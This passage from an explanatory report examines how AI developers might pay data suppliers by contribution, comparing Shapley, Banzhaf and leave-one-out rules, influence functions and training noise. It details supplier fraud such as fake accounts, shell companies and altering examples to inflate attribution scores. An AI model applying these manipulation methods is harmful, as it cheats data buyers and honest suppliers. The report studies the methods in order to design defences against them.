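where U is the model's score on the buyer's test. Suppose a chatbot answers 60% of the buyer's chemistry questions correctly before this training. Data from supplier A alone raises the score to 66%, data from supplier B alone does the same, and the two together raise it to 68%. Each supplier alone is worth 6 points, but both together are worth only 8 because their data overlaps.

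The simplest rule is leave-one-out, which pays each supplier for the loss the buyer would suffer without that supplier's data:

leave-one-out value of i = v(all suppliers) − v(all suppliers except i)

Without A, the buyer would still have 6 of the 8 points, so A's value is 2. B's value is also 2, and the two payments add up to 4, only half of the improvement.

To calculate the Shapley value, the buyer considers every order in which the suppliers could join and averages what each one adds on joining. A adds 6 points when joining first and 2 when joining second, for an average of 4. With n suppliers, the formula is

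Shapley value of i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S of suppliers other than i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of suppliers in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the suppliers in S join before i.

The Banzhaf value averages the same additions but gives every group equal weight:

Banzhaf value of i = [1 / 2^(n−1)] × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

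With two suppliers the two formulas always give the same result, so A and B again get 4 each. The results can differ once there are three suppliers. Suppose supplier C is also worth 6 alone, any two suppliers are worth 8 and all three are worth 9. Each supplier's Shapley value is then 3, and these add up to the full 9 points. Each Banzhaf value is 2.75, or 8.25 in total, so a buyer who wanted to pay out all 9 points would have to scale the payments up.

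The rules differ most when suppliers' data is interchangeable or useless apart:

| Data from A and B | Each alone | Together | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley or Banzhaf, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaps partly | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Is interchangeable | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Is useless apart | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

In the second row, leave-one-out pays the suppliers nothing for data that improved the model, because either supplier could replace the other. In the third row, where A and B might each hold one half of a set of translations, it credits them with a total of 16 points for an improvement of 8.

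### What the fairness axioms leave out

The Shapley value is popular in large part because it is the only formula that satisfies four axioms, which *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists. Efficiency requires the payments to add up to the whole improvement. Symmetry requires equal pay for two suppliers who would add the same amount to every group of other suppliers. The null-player axiom requires that a supplier who adds nothing to any group gets nothing. Linearity means that if the buyer adds the scores of two tests, each supplier's value is the sum of its values on the two.

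These rules divide a fixed improvement among fixed suppliers and do not account for what suppliers would do to earn more. Suppose A can switch to rarer data that adds 3 points, whether used alone or on top of B's data. The switch would raise the total from 8 to 9 but lower A's Shapley value from 4 to 3. Even with nobody cheating, A would earn more by continuing to collect data that largely repeats B's.

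Leave-one-out gives the right result in this case, raising A's pay from 2 to 3. It subtracts the value of everyone else's data from the total, and that value doesn't depend on A, so A's pay rises by exactly as much as the total does. But the money paid for 3 points may not cover A's costs, and the buyer can end up paying more than the data is worth, as with the translations.

The axioms also assume the list of suppliers is fixed, but one supplier can pose as several. Burnat and Davidson conclude that dividing value fairly in Shapley's sense does not automatically make honesty more profitable than cheating.

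### Hundreds of training runs

To calculate exact Shapley or Banzhaf values, the buyer has to train a model on every possible group of suppliers. That takes 2^n − 1 runs for n suppliers, which is 511 for nine and more than a million for 20. *Local Shapley* (2026) notes that the general problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a class of counting problems with no known fast solution.

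Buyers can instead estimate the values from a sample of the possible orders for adding data. *A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method by Ghorbani and Zou that adds data in a random order and stops once further additions barely change the score. This saves a lot of work, but a single order can still require many training runs.

*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) values nine sources of preference data with only nine training runs. The method trains one model on each source and uses those models to predict the effect of training on any combination of sources. If training on one source doubles the odds that a chatbot gives answer A rather than answer B, and training on another triples them, the method predicts that training on both makes the odds six times as high.

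The prediction is exact only if every training run reaches its theoretical optimum, which real runs don't. The researchers therefore compared it with models they trained on three, six or nine sources. The prediction's errors were at most twice the typical difference between two runs that differed only by chance. However, the researchers trained these models on one source after another, while developers often mix sources in a single run.

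The values also depended on which reward model was used as the test. Three reward models gave broadly similar results, but with one of them, two sources stood apart from the rest. A buyer therefore has to choose a test before valuing a dataset. The sources were parts of UltraFeedback, the dataset of AI ratings mentioned earlier, divided by where the prompts came from. The method has not yet been used to value the work of individual people.

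### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, how it would change if the buyer removed one training example. For example, a very simple model might be a single number, the average of 100 measurements. If the average is 50 and one measurement is 149, removing that measurement would lower the average to exactly 49. An influence function calculates how fast the average would move if that measurement counted for slightly less, then extends this rate to full removal, which gives an estimate of 49.01.

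Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, give the general formula for an example z:

influence of z = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here, ∇ℓ(z) is a gradient, a list of how the error on the example would change if each model parameter increased slightly. ∇L(test) is the same list for the error on the buyer's test. H describes how steeply the training error curves around the current parameters. The steeper the curve, the less the parameters change when one example is given more weight. A positive result means that giving the example more weight would raise the test error, so useful examples have negative influence.

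For a model with billions of parameters, H is far too large to calculate in full. Some methods approximate it. Others leave it out, multiply the two gradients entry by entry, and add up the products. If the sum is positive, a training step that reduces the error on the example should also reduce the error on the test. TracIn computes this sum at several saved stages of training and adds the results.

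A buyer can add up the scores of all of a supplier's examples, but the total can understate their combined effect. Removing any one of a thousand similar examples may barely affect the model, while removing all of them would make it much worse.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, study a payment rule that doesn't use the totals. For each test item, the buyer pays a fixed sum for each of the *k* most influential training examples. A supplier's share of the budget is

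share = places won by the supplier's examples / (k × number of test items)

With 1,000 test items and *k* set at 50, there are 50,000 paid places, and a supplier whose examples fill 2,000 of them gets 4% of the money. The scheme pays only the top examples because small contributions are harder to measure reliably. But an example that always ranks 51st earns nothing, so its supplier has a strong reason to push it up one place.

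### How much of the score is luck

Training the same model twice on the same data gives different results, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are partly random. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained models on many random subsets of a dataset and compared the variance due to randomness in training with the variance due to the choice of subset. The ratio was 3.43 for a small image classifier, 0.19 for the language model BERT and 0.39 for GPT-2.

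If a buyer trains only one model per subset, even a perfect attribution method would have a correlation with the observed results of 1/√(1 + 0.39), or about 0.85, for GPT-2 and only 0.48 for the image classifier. The effect of a supplier who provides a hundredth of the data would usually be even harder to measure, because leaving out so little data changes the model less, while the random variation between training runs stays the same.

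For example, suppose a vendor's data raises a test score by 0.1 points, and scores vary by chance between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The buyer would need about 200 runs with the data and 200 without it for the effect to be twice its standard error.

Vary and colleagues found a way to estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. Their method reproduced a standard evaluation with two to five times fewer runs. This reduces the compute needed to check attribution methods, but the researchers say that retraining still takes enough compute to limit such checks to small scales.

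The choice of formula also affects how much the payments depend on luck. With nine suppliers, the training run on one supplier's data alone has a weight of 1/9 in that supplier's Shapley value but only 1/256 in its Banzhaf value. Zhang, Bi and colleagues report a proof that, among formulas of this type, the Banzhaf value tolerates the most error in the test scores before the ranking of the data can change.

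### Attribution for large language models

Computing the scores is no longer the main obstacle. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three gradient-based methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four H200 chips. The test covered 512 training sequences and measured speed, not accuracy.

They tested accuracy on smaller models. They trained GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on 512 short passages, then retrained it 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. The best method's scores correlated at 0.845 with the actual changes in the model's error. This is a good result, but they kept the random elements of training the same in every run. A supplier paid on such a score would be paid for the effect in that one run, including any good or bad luck in the order of the data.

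*RL-IF* (2026) points out that most attribution methods assume a fixed set of training data. That assumption fails in reinforcement learning, which developers use to train a chatbot on a reward model's scores. An early example changes how the model behaves, and so changes the data it later produces and learns from. A method that measures only an example's effect on the next update misses this later effect.

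Even an accurate score only measures how a supplier's past data affected the model. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the examples that most influenced a model are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. A vendor whose chemistry data fixed a weakness last month may have little to add this month, so a buyer who orders more because of the old score could be disappointed.

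### Valuing individual preference labels

Min and colleagues applied influence functions to the labels used to train a reward model based on Llama-3-8B. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH dataset and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. They then calculated each label's influence on a separate set of comparisons in which the better answer was short. A randomly chosen flipped label looked more harmful than a randomly chosen unflipped one 80% of the time. When they flipped labels to favour flattering answers instead, the figure was 71%.

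They also looked for mistakes in the original labels and had people check the 100 labels that seemed most harmful, along with 100 chosen at random.

| Labels checked | Wrong | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful by influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 chosen at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

An expert reviewer who started with the labels scored as most harmful would therefore find more than three times as many mistakes as one who picked at random. But a buyer who docked pay for all 100 of those labels would penalise annotators for at least 38 correct ones. Since the test set favoured short answers, an annotator who rightly chose a long answer could easily look harmful.

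The method is fast enough for large datasets. Preparing 100,000 labels took 11.1 hours, or about 0.4 seconds each, and calculating the scores took another minute and a half. The test set can be small, since 50 comparisons were enough to detect the flipped labels accurately, but it has to resemble the training data. With a test set from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the 80% figure fell to 62%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

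To compare whole annotators, the researchers simulated an expert called Alice and a non-expert called Bob, who gave different weights to qualities such as correctness and length. They adjusted Bob's weights using influence scores based on 432 of Alice's labels, and his agreement with her rose by 15.8%. This is a promising way to coach annotators, though a real person might not adjust their weights so precisely.

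The experiment involved no payment. Bob's labels counted as harmful only because they differed from Alice's, so paying annotators by their total influence would again penalise unusual but sincere tastes. Adding up thousands of labels would only make the low score more certain.

### When a fixed fee is better

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, studied whether attribution is precise enough to pay musicians whose recordings train a music generator. In their model, each creator receives

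payment = fixed fee + royalty rate × attributed share × revenue

A noisy share makes the creator's income unpredictable, and the platform has to raise the fixed fee to make up for that. A platform that cared only about its own profit would therefore pay no royalty at all in the basic version of the model. The researchers add a second aim, that payments should follow true contributions, and derive the best royalty rate:

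royalty rate = informativeness / creator's dislike of risk

Informativeness is how much a creator's true contribution rises, on average, when the measured contribution rises by one unit. If the measurement noise is random, informativeness ranges from 0 for a useless measurement to 1 for a perfect one.

Researchers trained an audio model on the catalogues of 22 artists, then retrained it 22 times, leaving out a different catalogue each time. Two attribution methods ranked the artists about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of roughly 1,000. Dividing a fixed pot of money among the artists in proportion to their scores would cancel out any difference in scale common to all of them. It would not correct scores that pointed in the wrong direction, which one method produced for six artists and the other for three.

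At most one of the 22 artists in the audio test had a score precise enough for royalties to beat a fixed fee. In a second experiment, which used written melodies and harmonies by 100 artists, none of the artists did. For the typical artist in the audio test, the variance of the true contributions was about a twentieth of the variance of the noise, which gives an informativeness of about 0.05. With a risk aversion of 2, the royalty rate would be about 2.4%, compared with 25% if the two variances were equal.

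Some of the apparent error may come from the measure used to check the scores, because the result from a single retrained model per catalogue depends partly on chance. If so, a platform that wanted to pay royalties now would still have no reliable way to check its scores.

### Where payment by contribution exists

The clearest example is Index, which the search company Parallel launched on 19 May 2026 to pay websites when AI agents use their pages. Parallel calculates the payments by estimating each source's Shapley value, according to its announcement, *Introducing Index* (2026). *Parag Agrawal’s AI startup wants to pay publishers* (Nolan, 2026) reported the launch the same day, and *Compensation Design* (2026) cites Index as a real-world case. The announcement gives no payout figures, so it is better evidence of the scheme's design than of what publishers earn.

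Index also pays for a different kind of contribution, a page's use in an agent's current task rather than its effect on training. To see what a page adds, a company could have the agent repeat the task without it, which takes much less computation than retraining a model.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues give two more examples of the Shapley value in use. Google's Ads Data Hub uses it to divide credit for sales among advertising channels, but this does not involve paying anyone for data. They also write that Bittensor, a network that rewards computers for useful predictions, uses it to set rewards. Their description is brief and second-hand, so it is weak evidence of how the payments work. Reklaim, a marketplace for personal data, pays people according to how much data they share.

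Shapley payments to copyright owners are still a proposal in generative AI, which *Compensation Design* traces to a 2024 paper by Wang, Deng and others. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues report that existing music licences for AI training pay negotiated flat fees, and Parallel says the same of existing licensing deals for web content.

When AI developers test a batch before ordering more, as described earlier, the vendor's future work depends on the result, but the price of the batch already delivered may not. A rough measurement is enough to decide whether to order more, but dividing payment among hundreds of annotators by their effect on the model would require a separate estimate for each.

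## Copying data and splitting it between accounts

Shapley's formula divides an improvement among the suppliers on a list, and a supplier can add names to that list. A vendor can register a second company, or an annotator can open a second account, and submit a copy of the same data, or part of it, under the new name. Economists call this false-name manipulation, and computer scientists call it a Sybil attack.

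In the chemistry example, A's and B's data were worth 6 points each alone and 8 together, and each supplier's Shapley value was 4. Suppose B also submits a copy of its data under a second name. The copy doesn't improve the model, so there are still 8 points to divide. A now joins first in only a third of the possible orders. It adds 6 points in those orders and 2 in the rest, so its value falls to 3.33, and B's two names collect the remaining 4.67. B's manipulation gain, its total pay after gaming divided by its honest pay, is 4.67 / 4, or about 1.17.

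The table shows B's total pay as it submits the same data under more names.

| Names B uses | Shapley | Leave-one-out | Raw Banzhaf | Banzhaf, scaled to pay out all 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.57 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 4.36 |
| 10 | 5.64 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Under leave-one-out, B earns nothing once there is a copy, because interchangeable data earns nothing. Under raw Banzhaf, B still earns 4 points after the first copy and less after each further one. But the first copy also lowers A's Banzhaf value from 4 to 3, so B can reduce a competitor's payment without reducing its own. The payments then add up to only 7 points, and if the buyer scales them up to pay out all 8, making a copy becomes profitable again.

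*A Marketplace for Data* (2018) illustrates the problem with two sellers of identical data who each earn half the total. If one of them also submits a copy, that seller's share rises to two-thirds. For goods that cost nothing to duplicate, the paper proposes an extra fairness requirement that an original and all its copies together earn at most a small amount, ε, more than the original would have earned without the copies.

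### Which values resist copying

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, worked out which formulas resist copying. They assume that data has diminishing returns, so a supplier adds less to a larger group, and that a copy adds nothing to a group that already has the original. Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out values can all be written as

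value = Σ α(c) × z(c)

where z(c) is what the supplier adds, on average, to a group of c others, and α(c) is the weight the formula gives to groups of that size.

When B is honest, Shapley gives a weight of 1/2 to B joining nobody, which adds 6 points, and 1/2 to B joining A, which adds 2. After B makes one copy, the combined weights for its two names are 2/3 and 1/3. The copy shifts weight towards the smaller group, where B's data adds more. Under Banzhaf, both combined weights stay at 1/2 after the first copy and fall to 3/8 after the second.

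Han and colleagues prove that a formula resists copying if and only if copying never increases the total weight it puts on groups of up to p others, for any p and any number of copies. Banzhaf and leave-one-out meet this condition, but Shapley does not. Under Shapley, a copier's total score rises with every copy towards the value the data would have alone, which is 6 points for B, and the first copy adds the most.

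They also propose a Robust Shapley value, which reduces the weight on small groups. It would pay B's two names 2.67 points in total, so copying would cost B a third of its pay. But honest suppliers would also lose. In the earlier three-supplier example, each would receive 2 points instead of 3. As with Banzhaf, scaling the payments up would make copying profitable again, since B's two names would then collect 4.27 points.

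A copier can alter the copies slightly to make them harder to recognise. If an altered copy adds at most ε to the value of a group that already contains another version, k altered copies earn at most (k + 1)ε more than k exact ones.

Han and colleagues tested the formulas by training neural networks on one dataset of forest types and two of images. The copier's share of the payments rose under Shapley in every setting, while Banzhaf and the Robust Shapley value were robust to copying. The leave-one-out results depended heavily on randomness in training. Suppliers added less to larger groups, and extra copies added almost nothing, so the two assumptions were reasonable for these datasets.

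Not all data has diminishing returns. If A and B each own one half of a set of translations, each half is worthless alone. B then loses points under Shapley by submitting a copy under a second name. The two names share 2.67 points instead of the 4 B had with one, because either of B's copies can complete the set, but only A has the other half.

### Copying someone else's data

A supplier can also copy someone else's data. Lee and colleagues point out that Banzhaf and leave-one-out discourage genuine contributors from duplicating their own data, but don't deter "pure infringers", who contribute nothing original. If a newcomer, C, submits a copy of B's data, raw Banzhaf gives C 2 points and halves B's score from 4 to 2. Leave-one-out gives C nothing, but it also gives B nothing.

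*Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) deals with this by dividing the value of the original data among its creators and crediting a repackager only for the improvement it adds. In the example, A and B would keep their 4 points each and C would get nothing, however many copies it made. But the buyer has to know who created the data, and a copier has good reason to lie about that.

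*A Marketplace for Data* proposes a similarity penalty that lowers a seller's Shapley payment when its data resembles other data on sale. Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023), in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, object that this penalty leaves some revenue undistributed. A spiteful seller can also still exploit it by giving up some income to reduce a competitor's.

Falconer and colleagues propose a remedy for markets where each seller supplies a column of a table, such as wind measurements from one site, and the buyer uses the columns to make a forecast. To value a column, the buyer estimates how the forecast would do without some of the others. The usual method fills in a missing column with values estimated from the remaining columns, so a copy gets credit for information in another seller's column. Falconer and colleagues use a method from causal inference that prevents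 this, and they prove that copying no longer pays. But the proof covers linear forecasting models, and the remedy is designed for sellers of columns, while a vendor of training examples supplies rows.

*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) proposes another design that resists copying, but according to Falconer and colleagues, it requires every seller to have its own prediction task. That could suit hospitals that pool their records, but it suits annotation vendors less well because they usually have no model to improve.

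### Paying for variety

Xu, Wu and colleagues avoid the model altogether and value a dataset by the variety of its inputs. In *Validation Free and Replication Robust Volume-based Data Valuation*, they start from the formula

volume = √det(XᵀX)

where X is a table with one row for each example and one column for each feature. The determinant, det, is larger when the rows point in more different directions. Two examples with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a volume of 1. Adding ten copies of the first raises the volume to √11, or about 3.3, so the plain formula rewards copying too.

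They therefore divide the space of possible inputs into small cubes, replace all the examples in a cube with their average, and add a small bonus for the number of examples it contained. The buyer can set this bonus so that no amount of copying raises a dataset's value by more than about 10%. To guarantee that limit, the buyer would need to know how many examples there were before any copying, which it can only estimate. Honest data can also lose value if many of its examples are alike.

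Variety is only a rough guide to usefulness. When Xu and colleagues compared random datasets of equal size with up to ten features, the one with the larger volume led to smaller prediction errors more than half the time, which may be little better than chance. The benchmark paper *OpenDataVal* (2023) points out that volume ignores labels and so can't measure their quality. This makes it unsuitable for scoring preference work, where the buyer normally supplies the prompts and answers and the annotator adds only the label.

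### Splitting without copying

When suppliers' data is valuable only in combination, a supplier raises its total Shapley value by splitting its data between accounts, though copying the data would lower it. Burnat and Davidson give the example of two suppliers, A and B, whose data is worth 1 together and nothing separately, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If A divides its data between two names, the buyer needs both of A's parts and B's data. Each of the three then has a Shapley value of 1/3, so A collects 2/3 for the same data.

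In general, suppose the buyer needs the data of all n suppliers and one of them splits into k names. That supplier's share goes from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1), so

manipulation gain = nk / (n + k − 1)

This is 4/3 in the example. With ten suppliers, splitting into two names gives a gain of 1.82, and splitting into five gives 3.57.

Burnat and Davidson use the two-supplier case to prove that no payment rule can both pay every listed name its exact Shapley value and guarantee that no supplier gains by using several names. A rule that pays exact Shapley values must pay A 1/2 when A uses one name. If A uses two names, the rule must pay 1/3 to each of the three names listed, so A receives 2/3. The proof holds even if every group of suppliers is worth either 0 or 1 and adding data never lowers a group's value.

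The theorem does not rule out formulas other than Shapley. Raw Banzhaf would pay each of the three names 1/4, so A's total would remain 1/2, and it would fall if A used more names. But B's pay would drop from 1/2 to 1/4, and a quarter of the value would go unpaid. If the buyer scaled the payments up to distribute the full value, A would again get 2/3. Leave-one-out, the strictest rule against copying, does worst here. Removing any one of the three parts would eliminate all the value, so each part earns the full value and A's pay doubles from 1 to 2.

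Each additional name adds less than the one before, so even a modest cost per name limits splitting. Suppose the two suppliers' data is worth $12,000 together:

| Names A uses | A's total pay | Gain from the last name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,000 | – |
| 2 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| 3 | $9,000 | $1,000 |
| 4 | $9,600 | $600 |

If each extra name costs $800 to set up and run, A stops at three. The cost would have to exceed $2,000 to prevent splitting altogether. In the trade described earlier, sellers ask about $100 for an annotator account, which is far below that.

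### Shell companies

Splitting can also raise a supplier's total score when suppliers' data overlaps. Suppose A and B each have two equally useful batches of data. One batch is worth 4 points, two are worth 6, three 7.2 and four 8. A and B each get 4 points, as before. If B moves one batch to a second company, A's Shapley value is the average of 6, 3.2 and 2, or 3.73, and B's two companies get 4.27 in total.

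Lee and colleagues call this a shell-company attack. They prove that it pays, on average, for batches drawn at random from the same source whenever

U(s + 3) − 3U(s + 2) + 3U(s + 1) − U(s) > 0

where U(s) is the average value of s examples. In words, extra data adds less and less, but the decline slows down. This is a common pattern in machine learning. If A responds by splitting its own data in the same way, both suppliers are back at 4 points, and both now have the expense of running a second company.

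Their solution adds an axiom called faithfulness, under which a supplier's value must not change when other suppliers regroup their data. If B splits its data between two companies, A's pay therefore stays the same. The total also stays the same, so B's companies can only share what B had before. Only one rule, the Faithful Group Shapley Value, provably satisfies this axiom together with suitable versions of the original four. Under this rule, the buyer calculates a Shapley value for each example and pays each supplier the sum for its examples.

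In the example with four batches, each batch is worth 2 points, so A and B earn 4 points each no matter how many companies they use. The rule no longer gives each listed company the Shapley value it would have as a single unit, so this result does not contradict the incompatibility theorem.

Lee and colleagues tested the rule on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, which they trained further on 30 logo images from each of four brands. They split Google's images into groups of 20 and 10, and did the same with Sprite's. Under the ordinary group Shapley value, this increased the two brands' combined share of the royalties. Both brands earned more than Vodafone for images that the model generated from the prompt "A logo by Vodafone". The faithful version kept the shares stable.

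The rule assumes that the list of examples is fixed, so it doesn't prevent copying. If B submitted both of its batches twice, it would earn 4.64 points instead of 4. A supplier could also try to split one long document into several short examples. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates first but call this an ad hoc remedy. They regard a general defence against both copying and shell companies as an open problem.

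The calculation also takes a lot of computation. With the fast method, the number of model evaluations grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples, whereas adding up separate estimates for each example makes it grow with the square of that number. Even with the fast method, a vendor's 10,000 examples would require at least about 10,000 evaluations, and for a large language model each could require a training run.

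### Grouping near-identical data

Burnat and Davidson's answer to copying is to stop valuing names and value groups of matching data instead. They call the results quotient semivalues, after the mathematical term for treating equivalent things as one. The buyer proceeds as follows:

1. Compare the submitted data and link any items that seem to have the same origin, using evidence such as file fingerprints, similarity scores, timestamps or licence records.
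2. Put everything connected by a chain of links into one group.
3. Reduce each group to a representative sample, for example by removing exact duplicates.
4. Calculate the Shapley value, or another value of this type, for each group.
5. Divide each group's payment among the names in it.

In the chemistry example, B's original and its copy form one group. That group and A's data are worth 4 points each, so B's two accounts share the 4 points that B would have earned without the copy.

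Dividing a group's payment among its members can again reward a supplier for using extra accounts. Suppose B and an honest supplier, C, have independently submitted the same public data, and the buyer divides the group's payment equally among accounts. B gets half with one account, but would get two-thirds with two. The buyer could instead pay each account in proportion to how many of the group's distinct items it contributed, but would then need a fixed rule for deciding who owns an item that several accounts submitted.

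Burnat and Davidson prove that a supplier gains nothing if its manipulation leaves the groups and their representative samples unchanged, and if all its names together keep the same share of each group. When these conditions hold only roughly, they can usually still limit the gain:

gain ≤ A + L + D + 2Kη

Here, A measures how much the supplier's share within its groups changes, L is the value of groups that contain escaped copies, and D is the change in value of the supplier's existing groups. K is the number of groups, and η is the largest error in estimating a group's value. With ten groups and errors of up to 0.1 points, the last term alone allows a gain of 2 points, half of B's honest pay.

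Calculating pay from the reduced data protects the payments, but the duplicates still influence the final model if the developer trains it on everything submitted.

### Tests in DataMarket-Gym

Burnat and Davidson built a simulated data market, DataMarket-Gym, to test these rules. In the main experiment, eight suppliers each had 60 artificial examples, which the buyer used to train a simple classifier. One supplier then cheated, and the table shows its average manipulation gain over 50 runs.

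| Attack | Shapley | Raw Banzhaf | Quotient Shapley, using similarity | Quotient Shapley, true owners known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split among three names, no copies | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Exact copies under extra names | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Slightly altered copies under extra names | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Grouping by similarity was as effective as perfect knowledge of the owners at making copying unprofitable, but it did not reduce the gain from splitting. That gain was 1.60, well below the 2.4 that the formula gives for eight suppliers and three names, because the formula assumes that the buyer needs every supplier and here the data partly overlapped. Leave-one-out gains averaged around 0.4 but varied too much between runs to be a reliable basis for pay.

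Smaller tests on real images and news articles gave similar results. Under ordinary Shapley, slightly altered copies produced a gain of 1.07 with images and 1.72 with text. When the buyer knew the true owners, the gain was 1.00 with both. These copies were an easy test, though, because the researchers made them by adding small random changes to the numbers that represent each image or text. A supplier who had a chatbot reword every example could change the text much more and still contribute little that was new.

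### Copies that escape and strangers who get merged

The buyer sets how similar two items must be before it links them, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. If the threshold is too high, altered copies are not linked and count as new data. With news articles, thresholds up to 0.90 removed the gain, but at 0.95 and above the gain was 1.78, slightly more than with no defence.

A threshold that is too low merges the data of unrelated suppliers. Two suppliers can be merged even if their own examples aren't similar, because a chain of similar examples from other suppliers can connect them. If the buyer merges four suppliers into one group and pays every name equally, a supplier with three names gets three shares out of six instead of one out of four, which doubles their pay. This happened with STL-10, a collection of images, where quotient Shapley with a threshold of 0.65 or lower gave the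 cheater a gain of 2.00, while ordinary Shapley gave them no advantage.

Burnat and Davidson compared missed links with false ones by starting from the true owners and introducing mistakes at random. Missing 40% of the correct links raised the gain from altered copies to only 1.13. Wrongly linking 40% of unrelated pairs raised it to 2.46, compared with 1.71 under ordinary Shapley. False links are therefore the greater concern for a buyer who is unsure, at least if it pays every name equally. When 20% of unrelated pairs were wrongly linked, paying by the number of distinct items instead reduced the gain from 1.80 to 1.38. False links also moved money between honest suppliers.

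A buyer can look for a safe threshold in advance by simulating how often unrelated suppliers would end up in the same group. For STL-10, the researchers predicted before running the attack that thresholds of 0.78 or higher would work. The gain was 1.70 at 0.75 and 1.00 at 0.80, so the prediction was good. But this method assumes that the buyer knows roughly how cheaters will alter their copies.

Even a perfect similarity score would not settle what counts as cheating. Zhang, Bi and colleagues note in their survey of data markets that the line between duplication and data augmentation is unclear. Developers often deliberately train on reworded questions or mirrored images because these variations can improve a model. A vendor who supplies useful variations could earn nothing extra for them if the buyer groups them with the originals.

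### Checking who owns the accounts

Comparing data can't reveal a split in which every example appears only once, because the parts may be no more alike than data from unrelated suppliers. Loosening the similarity threshold makes the problem worse. In DataMarket-Gym, the gain from splitting rose from 1.60 under ordinary Shapley to 1.84 when the buyer used a similarity threshold of 0.85. Records of where each example came from reveal the split only if they name the owner.

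The Faithful Group Shapley Value avoids this problem by making ownership irrelevant, but a buyer who only has the resources to value whole suppliers must find out which accounts belong together. Burnat and Davidson list evidence such as links between accounts, patterns of behaviour, licence records and the "know your customer" identity checks that banks use. They also cite Douceur's 2002 argument that an open network can't stop people from creating multiple identities without a trusted authority or a scarce resource that each identity uses up. An identity document provides the trusted authority, and a deposit or registration fee provides the scarce resource.

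Checks on suppliers also burden honest ones, especially small ones. If an identity check costs $100 in fees and time, it takes 1% of the income of a vendor selling $10,000 worth of data, but a third of the income of someone selling $300 worth. Burnat and Davidson warn that better records of where data came from also reduce suppliers' privacy. A freelancer may have good reasons not to tell a buyer their legal name or list their sources.

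Account checks can also wrongly link separate suppliers. Two annotators who share a flat may have the same internet address and the same bank, and two small vendors may use the same accountant. If the buyer treats either pair as one supplier, it may underpay both. Burnat and Davidson point out that when two accounts submit identical data, a buyer can't tell from the submissions alone whether they came from one person or two.

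## Altering data so that it looks influential

A supplier that uses one account and submits no copies can still raise its score by changing its examples. An example can strongly affect a model's results on the buyer's test, and so earn a high attribution score, without teaching the model anything useful.

### Why unusual examples score highly

The simple model from earlier is a single number, the average of 100 measurements. Suppose 99 of them average 49, and the true value, which the buyer uses as its test, is 52. The last measurement is 149 because someone misread the scale. This mistake raises the average from 49 to 50 and so cuts the squared error from 9 to 4. A perfect measurement of 52 would have raised the average only to 49.03 and cut the squared error to 8.82. The mistake therefore gets about 28 times as much credit as a perfect measurement would.

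The mistake helped only because the other measurements happened to be too low. If the true value had been 48, the mistake would have made the model worse, and a score that subtracts harm would penalise the supplier. The payment rule described earlier has no such penalty, because the buyer pays a fixed sum for the *k* most influential examples on each test item. An example that shifts the model a lot in an arbitrary direction therefore earns money on the test items it happens to help and loses none on those it harms.

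Larger models have the same bias. An example that a model predicts badly usually has a large gradient, and the influence formula multiplies by that gradient, so outliers, the examples that don't fit the rest, tend to get large scores, positive or negative. Finding outliers was one of the first uses of influence functions in statistics, according to Wang and colleagues, who cite a 1977 paper. Some outliers are valuable, such as the only records of a rare disease, but others are typing errors, and the buyer can't tell from a high score alone which kind it has bought.

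*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) reports a similar problem in language models. Attribution often picked out long, irrelevant texts unless the researchers corrected for gradient size. They also found that the texts stating a fact are often not the ones that most affect the model's predictions about it.

### Small changes, large payments

Wang and colleagues measured how much a dishonest supplier could gain by altering its data. In their scenario, the buyer trains a model, buys more data, and retrains, keeping most of the old data. The dishonest supplier joins in the second round and may make only small changes to real examples, because crude changes would be easy to spot. It cannot see the other suppliers' data, the buyer's exact test set, the model's internals, or any influence scores.

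The researchers tried two attacks that differ in what the supplier knows. In the Shadow Attack, the supplier knows enough about the buyer's kind of data and training method to build imitation models. In the Outlier Attack, it can only submit inputs to the buyer's current model and see the answers, as any chatbot customer can. This attack relies on the bias towards outliers.

In most of the image tests, the buyer's second training set had 11,000 images, including 100 from the dishonest supplier. The table shows the supplier's pay after altering its data, as a percentage of what it would have earned with unaltered data.

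| Data and model | Attribution method | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), logistic regression | Influence functions | 456% | 644% |
| Handwritten digits (Digits), small neural network | Data Shapley | 286% | 195% |
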